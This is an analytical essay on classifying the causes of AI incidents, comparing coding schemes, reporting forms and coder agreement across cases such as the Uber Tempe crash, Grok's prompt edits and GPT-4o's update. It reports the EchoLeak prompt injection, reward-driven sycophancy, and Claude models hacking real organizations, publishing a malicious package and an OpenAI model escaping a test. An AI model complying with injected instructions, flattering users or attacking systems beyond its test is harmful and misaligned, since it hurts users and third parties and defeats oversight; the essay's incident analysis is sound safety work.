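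In Raji and Dobbe's second driving case, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in Florida in 2016. The system was interruptible in the sense that alignment researchers use, since the driver could have overridden it, but the driver did not react. The NTSB named overreliance on automation among the causes. This case supports Raji and Dobbe's point better than the Tempe case does, because being able to interrupt a system does little to help a driver who has stopped paying attention.

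The cases from outside driving are weaker evidence about accidents. One is the lawsuit against Netflix for exposing customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. Another is a cancer advice tool that IBM built with the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center for $62 million. Privacy laws kept it from learning from patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe illustrate its rigidity with a new drug from 2018, which led doctors to revise the lung cancer guidelines after results from only four patients with the disease. They then say the programme closed because no physician had the confidence to use the tool. But their reference for the closure dates from 2017, so the drug cannot have been part of the reason.

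Raji and Dobbe draw three lessons: look at mistakes in engineering practice as well as in theory, test safety problems against real cases, and consider everyone a system affects instead of only its designer's intentions. The first is the most useful for cause codes. They name task design, validation, integration and maintenance as places where safety problems arise, and an investigator could turn each into a code, though they do not do so themselves. Dobbe has since renewed the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system safety reply to the International AI Safety Report.

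### Raji and colleagues' list of failures

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that critics of AI too often assume that the products work. From more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC collection, they kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which a product sold as AI or as data-driven had failed and caused harm. They labelled these cases and regrouped the labels over several rounds into ten kinds of failure.

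| Group | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness; adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities |

The first and last groups have no counterpart in the triad. Software that claims to detect criminality from a face belongs in the first, because no version of it could work. Raji and colleagues illustrate the last with Amazon's sale of face recognition to police. Amazon said that police should accept only matches with at least 95 percent confidence, but its promotional material used 80 or 85 percent, and at least one police customer did not know that the default needed changing. Someone using the triad might code the resulting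 false matches as specification. The code "misrepresented capabilities" makes it easier to see the repair, which is to change the default or tell customers to change it.

However, Raji and colleagues looked for how the product itself was connected to the failure and set aside "meta" failures in its surroundings, so their list does not cover organizational causes. They file the Tempe crash under missing safety features. That fits the absent alert well enough, but the car did have a camera, whose videos supervisors did not watch, and Volvo's automatic braking, which engineers had switched off. A code that suggests adding a feature would mislead Uber about both.

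Another of their cases has an organizational cause that the same code doesn't capture. Idaho used a formula to set how much help people with disabilities received, and its developers had discarded two-thirds of the records behind it because of errors. State officials could hear appeals, but they felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. For this safeguard to work, Idaho needed to give them more power. Despite such gaps, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the list in its chapter on malfunctions.

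### Whether assurance already covers oversight

The triad's assurance category does not remove the need for organizational codes, because it covers only cases where people "could not" monitor or control a running system. In the Tempe crash, the operator could have controlled the car. According to the NTSB, the car left a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg in plain view ahead, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of her. Allowing for when a driver might first have noticed her, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to react.

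One part of the crash does satisfy the strict definition. The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before, too late for anyone to act. This resembles the autopilot that hands over control just before a collision, and the fix in both cases is an earlier alert.

If assurance also covers people who could have stepped in and did not, as in the ambulance scenario, it covers the operator's inattention. Her supervisors are harder to include because they were supposed to monitor a person, not an AI system, although they too could have done their monitoring. A coder who stretches assurance to include them has one code for the phone, the late alert, the unwatched videos and the empty passenger seat, which require, respectively, a stricter phone policy, a software change, more of the supervisors' time and a second salary. Assurance can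 therefore be made to cover oversight, but readers could then no longer tell from the code what to repair.

The word "assurance" adds to the difficulty because it has another meaning in transport. There, "safety assurance" is one of the four parts of a safety management system, and means continually checking whether existing precautions work and looking for new risks. The NTSB cites Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a failure of this kind. A coder trained in transport safety would therefore enter "assurance" for the unwatched videos, while one following CSET's definition would not.

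### Whether organizational codes fit every accident

Organizational codes do little to distinguish one accident from another, because after any accident an investigator can find something that managers failed to do.

Uber's earlier record shows how this can happen. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while the software was driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two, a passer-by vandalized it. In one, the test car hit a bent post, and in another it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. Uber presumably had no safety division at the time, so "inadequate safety culture" would fit all 37, including rear-end collisions that a safety division could hardly have prevented.

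Some of the NTSB's evidence for that finding has the same defect. The NTSB cites Uber's failure to enforce its drug-testing policy and its lack of a fatigue programme, although it found no evidence that the operator was affected by drugs or fatigued. These facts may be relevant to judging the company, but they do not help to explain why Herzberg died.

Narrower codes work better because an investigator can rule them out. The NTSB found that the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the software played no part, and neither did impairment, fatigue or the mechanical condition of the car. A coder using HFACS would therefore leave out the codes for fatigue and poor training, and someone planning a fix would not start with more training.

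"One operator instead of two" also distinguishes Uber's operation at the time of the crash from comparable ones. Uber had used two operators until a few months earlier, and Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, still did. Unlike "safety culture", the description identifies a decision that managers could have made differently, though the comparison does not prove that a second operator would have saved Herzberg.

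The complaint is therefore fair against the broadest organizational codes, and equally fair against specification in its broad sense. A sensible rule would be to enter an organizational code only when the investigator can name a decision and the step in the accident that it affected. This rule would keep the missing second operator and the unwatched videos but exclude the unenforced drug tests.

### Causes for AI agents

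An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing, buying things or writing code. When an agent causes harm, there is often no human operator to place at the lowest level of HFACS, so Ezell and colleagues place the agent there. They list 46 factors in three categories of causes.

| Category | What it covers | Example of a factor |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | A system prompt that encourages unwanted behaviour |
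| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Instructions that conflict |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and action | Failing to notice relevant information |

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and they result from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four types of cognitive error with an assistant that adds payments to a website. It could overlook existing code (observation), fail to grasp that subscribers pay every month (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). They use these types to describe behaviour and do not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

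They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor is scaffolding that did not filter out the instructions or block the disclosure. The contextual factor is an inbox that anyone can write to. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might settle this, although it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

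For an engineer, this is a clear improvement on the triad. A coder could correctly enter robustness for EchoLeak, but the three categories also show that one team could improve the filter while another restricts what Copilot reads. The scheme has codes for prompt edits and many integration faults too. When xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A coder using Ezell and colleagues' scheme can record the prompt as the cause.

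They acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but it also encodes the task. They advise using whichever category helps to find a repair, or both. That is good advice for investigating one incident, but it would make totals from different investigators hard to compare.

The larger gap is that none of the 46 factors in Ezell and colleagues' scheme is organizational, even though they borrow from HFACS the idea of a chain of causes that starts with organizational practices. Their categories correspond roughly to the two lower levels of HFACS and leave out supervision and the organization. In the Grok case, a coder can record the prompt but not whether anyone reviewed the change before it went live. If the scheme were applied to Tempe, it would describe the relabelling of Herzberg in more detail than any other list here, but it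 would have no factor for the second operator.

The evidence they ask companies to keep is similarly limited: activity logs, technical documentation with records of changes, and information about tools. An investigator could use it to establish what the agent did and which version did it. Sidhu and colleagues would add records of the organization, including its oversight structures and how it approves changes or escalates concerns. At Tempe, the NTSB relied on personnel files, company policies and interviews with operators, none of which a software log would have contained.

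Sidhu and colleagues' July 2026 survey gives this framework and Mylius's fault trees as its two examples of causal analysis of single AI incidents. Neither fully applies HFACS or CAST, which both depend on an investigator with access to the people involved. AI incidents outside transport seldom get such an investigator. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed an independent agency, modeled on the transport safety boards, to look for the root causes of significant AI incidents. Without such an agency, a coder will usually learn about staffing, supervision and review only when the company chooses to describe them.

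## What the records show and how far coders agree

Few people who code AI incidents have the access that investigators had at Tempe. Most have only a document that someone else wrote, and if it leaves out the cause, they can't identify the cause with any list of codes. A comparison of codes therefore has to account for what each group of coders read and whether two people who read the same record chose the same code.

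### News reports and company records

An alert that Chen and colleagues reproduce from Microsoft's records shows how much insiders can see. A monitor raises it when more than 4 percent of a service's calls fail within an hour. The alert lists five kinds of error, of which the most frequent are failed calls to another service (52 cases) and timeouts (13). Six cases, near the bottom of the list, are failed logins caused by expired secret keys. A customer would have noticed only that requests were failing, but an engineer could check the keys at once.

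The alert does not establish the cause, because some of the five errors may have caused others. Its wording could also mislead a coder, because the message about the keys contains the term "configuration issue" for a problem that is an operation error under Chen and colleagues' definitions.

For severe incidents, their coders had the alert, a written root cause, the steps that ended the incident and the discussion among the on-call engineers. Ranganathan and colleagues used postmortems, logs and performance dashboards, and checked their entries with the engineers.

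Editors of the AIID had around four public reports per incident in 2024, and these often lack the facts needed to tell one cause from another. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of crashes involving the same model of autonomous vehicle, which may have different causes, though the reports often lack the technical details to show this. In another case, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors cannot tell when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. If the software changed over the years, a single cause code may cover several versions with different faults.

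Companies do not always know the cause either. A customer may have adapted a model or connected it to other software, and a language model's answer depends on text that the user supplies. Sidhu and colleagues add that signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and application developers, none of whom sees them all. What a company knows may also differ from what it publishes. Facebook's apology after incident 72 did not explain the translation fault, which an internal postmortem might have named in a sentence.

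### What official forms ask about the cause

Mandatory reporting could narrow this gap because insiders must write an account for someone outside the company. The main schemes differ in how much information they require about causes.

| Scheme | What it asks about the cause | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (draft form) | What went wrong and the likely cause; later, possible root causes | Unclear after a postponement |
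| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The chain of events; later, a root cause analysis | In force |
| OECD framework | How the system was linked to the incident, with several optional questions | Not binding |
| California SB 53 | Nothing specific | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Regulators may add questions about incidents | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form with boxes for the kind of harm but none for the kind of cause. Companies describe the cause in their own words, including the "possible root causes /causative factors" requested in the final report. Free text suits an unusual accident better than a fixed list would, but someone would have to read and code every answer before counting causes. The form also covers the serial number and the software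 and firmware versions, but not what changed shortly before the incident. An investigator looking for a trigger, such as a prompt edit, would find it there only if the company mentioned it.

The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act was to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Sharing of information on serious incidents*. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear whether the postponement covers Article 73.

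A separate reporting duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Commission published a reporting form for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the required information. The initial report covers the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. The company later adds a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the harm and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

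This is the most demanding question about cause in any of the five schemes. It mentions inputs and failed safeguards, which overlap with robustness and assurance, although neither word appears. It does not specifically cover staffing, review or incentives, so a company could describe in detail how a safeguard failed without explaining why nobody had tested it.

The OECD's framework comes closest to a list of cause codes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory criterion covers how the AI system is related to the incident and has six possible answers: direct cause; contributing factor; failure to act; overreliance and intentional misuse; human error; and failure to comply with the law. Reporters can choose several and add an explanation. Optional questions cover whether the incident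 involved wrongful use, the training data, the model, or an interaction between AI systems.

Some of these answers combine causes that need different repairs. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" covers both a physician who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnosis tool and someone who uses face recognition to watch people without their consent. "Human error" covers developers, operators and users, and its description of operator error includes incorrect system configuration along with lack of skill and inadequate monitoring. Configuration therefore has no answer of its own, although it accounted for about a quarter of the severe AI incidents in Chen and colleagues' study. A reporter could also enter flawed training data twice, once as a developer's error and once under the question about data.

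Perset and colleagues designed the framework for anyone who wants to report an incident, so the choices are simple. They suggest that authorities may want more information about causes from people with privileged access. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission says it seeks to align with the OECD's framework, but its draft form does not include the six answers.

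California requires much less. Its law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's reporting system must collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer may explain the cause in the statement but does not have to. The reasons for qualifying can resemble a cause. For example, one kind of critical safety incident is loss of control that injures or kills someone, which is close to an assurance failure but does not explain how the developer lost control.

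California accepts reports from developers and the public through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new New York state office may also require information after an incident, which could include causes.

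The triad does not appear in the Commission's draft form, the OECD's criteria or California's list. The OECD does include "robustness" alongside fairness and privacy, but in a question about which principles of trustworthy AI the incident affected.

Better reports to governments might not help the editors of public databases. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. If the reports contain no cause codes, readers may learn little about causes from the totals.

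### GMF, a scheme for thin reports

Pittaras and McGregor designed GMF on the assumption that annotators would have to work from incomplete reports. They divided the task into three parts, ordered by how easily an outsider can find the answer. The goal is what the system was for, such as face recognition, and news reports nearly always reveal it. The method is the technology behind the system, which outsiders can often work out. The failure cause is the technical reason for the harm, and identifying it usually requires expert judgement.

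An annotator first enters the system's goal, then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to see which methods those systems used. The annotator uses these incidents, the incident report and expert knowledge to choose a likely method, then searches for incidents that share both the goal and the method to find likely failure causes. For example, if a news story says only that a shop's camera misidentified a customer, earlier face recognition incidents could suggest both the kind of software and its usual weaknesses.

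Annotators label each code "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if they think it is probably right. They also attach the passages that support the code and can add their reasoning, so readers can challenge the code.

In the first trial, in 2022, researchers and engineers annotated 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database. They entered an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes per incident, and labelled 51 percent of these codes "potential". The share among failure causes was probably higher, because goals are easy to identify. If every goal was "known", about 61 percent of the methods and failure causes were "potential".

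The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the codes annotators have used most often since then. The table gives the top three in each group.

| | Labelled "known" | Labelled "potential" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Autonomous driving (37), face recognition (24), chatbot (18) | Code generation, voice generation, image tagging (1 each) |
| Method | Visual object detection (74), image segmentation (50), convolutional neural network (47) | Convolutional neural network (39), transformer (33), regression (24) |
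| Failure cause | Generalization failure (68), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42) | Limited dataset (26), distributional bias (25), generalization failure (24) |

Annotators hardly ever had to guess the goals, as expected, but the failure causes do not follow the expected pattern. Across the five most frequent codes of each kind, which the page lists, failure causes have 232 "known" and 110 "potential" entries, while methods have 233 and 138. Annotators thus seem at least as confident about why a system failed as about how it worked, although they are supposed to infer the failure partly from the method. Less frequent codes could change this comparison.

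This is probably because many of the "known" causes are broad or visible from outside. A journalist can see that a company did not explain its system, which is enough for "lack of transparency". Generalization failure, in which a model performs badly on cases unlike its training data, is not much narrower than robustness. More specific diagnoses, such as a limited dataset or missing attributes in the data, are more prominent on the "potential" list. GMF therefore gives an outsider more detail than the triad mainly when the annotator is willing to guess, though it marks which codes are guesses.

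Relying on earlier incidents can also spread errors. If annotators wrongly attributed several early face recognition failures to a limited dataset, later annotators would find that code in their searches and be more likely to use it again. The "potential" label gives some protection if annotators notice it on the older records.

GMF also leaves out most incidents, and in 2024 only 188 of more than 750 had GMF codes. The AIID's editors note that the scheme does not suit cases such as malicious deepfakes, where people do harm with a system that has no technical fault. Pittaras and McGregor hoped to add the views of people from other fields later, because incidents usually have several kinds of cause and prevention depends partly on how organizations work.

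### Measuring agreement

If two people read the same report and choose different codes, at least one of the codes tells readers little about the incident. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of incidents on which both coders chose the same code. But coders who chose at random would also agree sometimes, especially if the list is short. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

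Here pₒ is the share of incidents on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into specification and robustness.

| | Coder B: specification | Coder B: robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: specification | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Coder A: robustness | 10 | 40 | 50 |
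| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 incidents, so observed agreement is pₒ = 0.80. Each coder uses each of the two codes half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose that both coders read specification broadly and each apply it to 90 of the 100 incidents. They agree on specification 80 times and never on robustness. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. The coders agree slightly less often than chance would predict because they assign robustness to different incidents. Raw agreement can therefore be high when one category fits almost everything, even if coders cannot reliably tell the categories apart.

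The standard formula for kappa also assumes one code per incident. CSETv0 allowed several, so a researcher would have to treat each category as a yes-or-no question and calculate kappa separately for each. GMF would be even harder to test because annotators enter several causes and can add new ones to the list.

### The published values

Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.930 for root causes, 0.921 for symptoms and 0.893 for fixes, all close to full agreement. They drew up their categories from 40 percent of the incidents, checked them on another 20 percent and measured agreement on the rest. Using a separate set to measure agreement was good practice, but they went through several rounds of labelling and kept the best result, so a new pair of coders would probably agree less often. The number of incidents is confidential, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error.

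Ranganathan and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 for their four categories. Two people first tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the 156 incidents and revised it where they disagreed. Five engineers then coded about 31 incidents each. To measure agreement, the researchers had a random sample of 31 incidents coded a second time. They do not mention excluding the trial incidents from this sample, so about six of the 31 may be incidents used to develop the rulebook.

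Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.89 runs from 0.75 to 1.00. If the 31 incidents fell into the four categories in the same proportions as all 156, chance agreement would be about 43 percent, and a kappa of 0.89 would mean 29 matches and two mismatches. One more mismatch would lower kappa to 0.83. Ranganathan and colleagues report raw agreement of about 90 percent, which is closer to 28 matches than to 29.

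Both studies show that engineers can consistently apply a list of technical causes to records like Microsoft's, but not that the same list would work on news reports. Chen and colleagues' coders had a root cause analysis for every incident, so much of their work was matching a written explanation to a category. That may be why they agreed as closely on causes as on symptoms, which are normally easier to observe. An AIID annotator often has to find an explanation before choosing a category.

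The lists also had an advantage over the triad because their makers built and refined them on incidents from the same company. The triad came from a classification of research problems, and CSET's annotators applied it to translation software, surgical robots and children's videos. Coders using a list made for one company's AI services would probably agree less on such a mixed collection.

Rules for choosing a single code, such as Ranganathan and colleagues' rule of taking the first cause in the summary, raise agreement further. But coders who follow such a rule perfectly can still miss the cause that matters most for preventing another incident.

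Kappa measures consistency between coders, not accuracy. If a postmortem gives the wrong component as the cause, as Paul and Nandy's account of the altered threshold may do, two careful coders will both repeat the mistake.

Outsiders cannot calculate kappa for the triad from the AIID, because it shows only the final codes. CSET's later taxonomy, which dropped the triad, offers only indirect evidence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between that taxonomy's annotators. Some differences remained, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. The paper gives no figure for them.

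The MIT AI Risk Initiative makes a similar comparison. It says the language model that codes its incidents agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That would be a low standard if the experts often disagreed, so a reader needs to know how well they agree to judge the model's result.

Agreement under HFACS depends partly on how finely the coders divide the causes. If two coders put Uber's removal of the second operator at different levels, the disagreement would lower kappa, even though both had identified the same decision. Merging the two upper levels would raise kappa, but readers would no longer know from the code whether to look at the supervisors or at senior managers.

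A fair comparison would have the same people code the same incidents under each list, using incidents that were not used to design any of the lists. They would code first from news reports and then from internal records. If agreement on the triad rose sharply with the internal records, any earlier disagreement would have come mainly from the lack of detail in the news reports. If agreement stayed low, the definitions would be the more likely cause.

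## The same incidents coded under each scheme

No one seems to have compared the schemes on the same incidents yet, but four incidents that developers explained publicly give some idea of how a comparison might turn out. A coder can give each incident a code from the triad, a software engineering code and an organizational code, then check which one leads to the fixes the developer announced. Four incidents chosen for their public explanations can illustrate how the codes differ, but they can't show how often one does better than another. A coder who already knows the fixes can also easily pick a code that fits them, and the fixes a company announces may not be the ones that work.

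The triad codes below follow the CSETv0 definitions, with a note where a stricter reading changes the result. The software codes identify the faulty part or the change that triggered the incident. An organizational code requires the coder to name a decision and the step in the incident that it affected. The same rule excluded the unenforced drug tests from the coding of the Tempe crash.

### Grok's edited prompt

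In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" after someone at Elon Musk's company xAI edited its system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every conversation. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed the edit, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. The person who made the edit had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. The Decoder dates the edit to the early hours of 14 May and reports that xAI has since restored the earlier prompt.

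Specification is the most likely of the three codes, because xAI did not want these replies. But Grok was following its instructions, and the employee presumably wanted something close to what the edit asked for, so the code fits only if the coder treats xAI, rather than the employee, as the operator. Robustness fits only if the coder counts the system prompt as an abnormal input. Assurance does not fit on a strict reading, because xAI could control Grok as soon as it noticed the problem.

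The software code, "prompt edit", describes the trigger, so an engineer can see what to undo. Because an unreviewed edit had reached the public version, a coder could record the root cause as IBM's "build/package/merge", which includes mistakes in change management.

The organizational code is a review process that staff could bypass. A coder could also record the employee's breach of policy as an unsafe act. But in February 2025 Grok had followed instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025), and xAI had also blamed that change on an individual, a former OpenAI employee. Two such edits in three months suggest that the weakness was in the process as well as the people.

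xAI announced three fixes. It would publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. The prompt edit code leads to the first and the organizational code to the second. Assurance, read loosely, leads to the monitoring team. Specification leads to none of them, because it sends an engineer to the model's goals or training, and xAI did not announce a change to either.

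### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

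OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

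Of the four incidents, this one fits the triad best. The reward OpenAI used in training differed from what it wanted, which is how Leike and colleagues defined a specification problem in 2017. The coder therefore doesn't need the broad reading. The code also points to a repair. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to refine its training.

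The software codes are less helpful here. A coder can enter the release of a new model as the trigger, and going back to the old version, the usual remedy for a bad release, did end the incident. The root cause could be coded as an integration fault, since each change had seemed beneficial by itself. The remedy for that would be to test the changes together, but OpenAI had already done so, and the combined model did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users.

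None of those evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made it part of the release process. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and a week later called that decision wrong. The coder can therefore point to a specific decision, made at the last step where OpenAI could have stopped the update.

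OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy and listed six changes to its process. These included letting behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements looked good, and giving hands-on testing more weight. None of the changes involved the reward signals. The specification code thus leads to the fixes in the first post, while the organizational code leads to nearly all of those in the second. A coder who had only the first post would have had no grounds for the organizational code, because that post does not mention the testers' doubts.

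Assurance does not apply under the 2021 definition, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and could withdraw the model. The ICLR workshop's wording also covered understanding a system before its release, so the missing test would count as an assurance failure.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, complained that its work had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. Worse programming help is hardly harm or near-harm, so this episode might not qualify as an AI incident, but it is still useful because Anthropic measured the effect of a prompt edit.

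On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Based on its tests, Anthropic expected slightly worse answers and much shorter waits. Users noticed the drop in quality, and most of them kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

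On 26 March, Anthropic changed how the program handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. When the user returned, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model then had no record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

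On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

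The software codes "configuration error", "code defect" and "prompt edit" fit these changes very well, because each describes what Anthropic changed to end the problem. The defect is also an integration fault, since Anthropic places it where Claude Code's handling of past conversation meets two other parts of the system. This helps to explain why Anthropic is letting its automated code reviewer see more of the surrounding code. It decided to do so after giving the reviewer the faulty change again with the code of the related programs included, a test in which Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

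The triad's codes fit some incidents better than others. The lower default gets no code, because the system did as Anthropic had told it and performed about as the tests had predicted. The deleted reasoning fits specification only in the broad sense, or robustness if the coder treats a long pause as an unusual condition. The word limit is a specification failure in the strict sense, because Anthropic had asked for shorter answers but wanted them to be of the same quality. That code describes the fault at least as well as "prompt edit" does.

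Two organizational codes are available. Anthropic tested the word limit too narrowly before releasing it, and many of its employees used a different build of the program from the one its customers had. The company announced fixes for both. The second code is weaker than it looks because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when it tested the public build.

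The three causes affected different users at different times, and from outside they looked like one general decline. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 of the model's actions, in which Stella Laurenzo found that the model reasoned less deeply and had become quicker to edit code before researching it. InfoQ considers these symptoms close to those in Anthropic's account. Even with evidence this detailed, a coder could not tell whether to record the cause as a setting, a bug or a prompt.

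### What the code "prompt edit" leaves open

A prompt edit resembles a configuration change, since it alters a running system without changing the program or the model. But an engineer can usually look up what a setting does, while the effect of an English sentence depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. This difference is a reason to give prompt edits their own code. Anthropic's word limit, for example, did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, and the company now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt.

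Prompt edits are quick to make, which is why OpenAI used one as a stopgap while it prepared to withdraw its update. A prompt edit among the fixes is therefore not evidence that a prompt caused the incident.

The code "prompt edit" records what changed but not how the change got through. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an xAI code update on 7 July 2025 unexpectedly brought obsolete instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic messages. In the earlier Grok incident, in May, an employee had evaded the review, while Anthropic had tested its word limit for weeks. All three incidents would get the same code, but xAI needed tighter control over who could change the prompt after the May incident and had to remove the obsolete code after the July one, while Anthropic needed better tests. A coder would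 have to add whether the edit had bypassed review, gone unnoticed or passed an inadequate test.

Outsiders can seldom supply that detail, because they usually learn of a prompt edit only if the developer admits to it. The AI Incident Database records the July incident as unintentional and post-deployment, labels that would fit almost any faulty update. xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison found that one of the instructions xAI blamed in July did not appear in the published history. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand and suggested automating the updates. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no transparency about the system prompts of frontier models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

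### Claude's cybersecurity tests

The prompt was only a contributing cause in the fourth case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In the tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag", on a fictional target's machine. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

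Anthropic had started looking for incidents after OpenAI reported that OpenAI models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the OpenAI incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, but the codes below rely on Anthropic's own account.

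Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. All four began with an open connection, but the models behaved differently.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, in four runs | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software, which 15 systems installed | Repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated |
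| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Thought it was on a replica of the internet, then realized its mistake and stopped |
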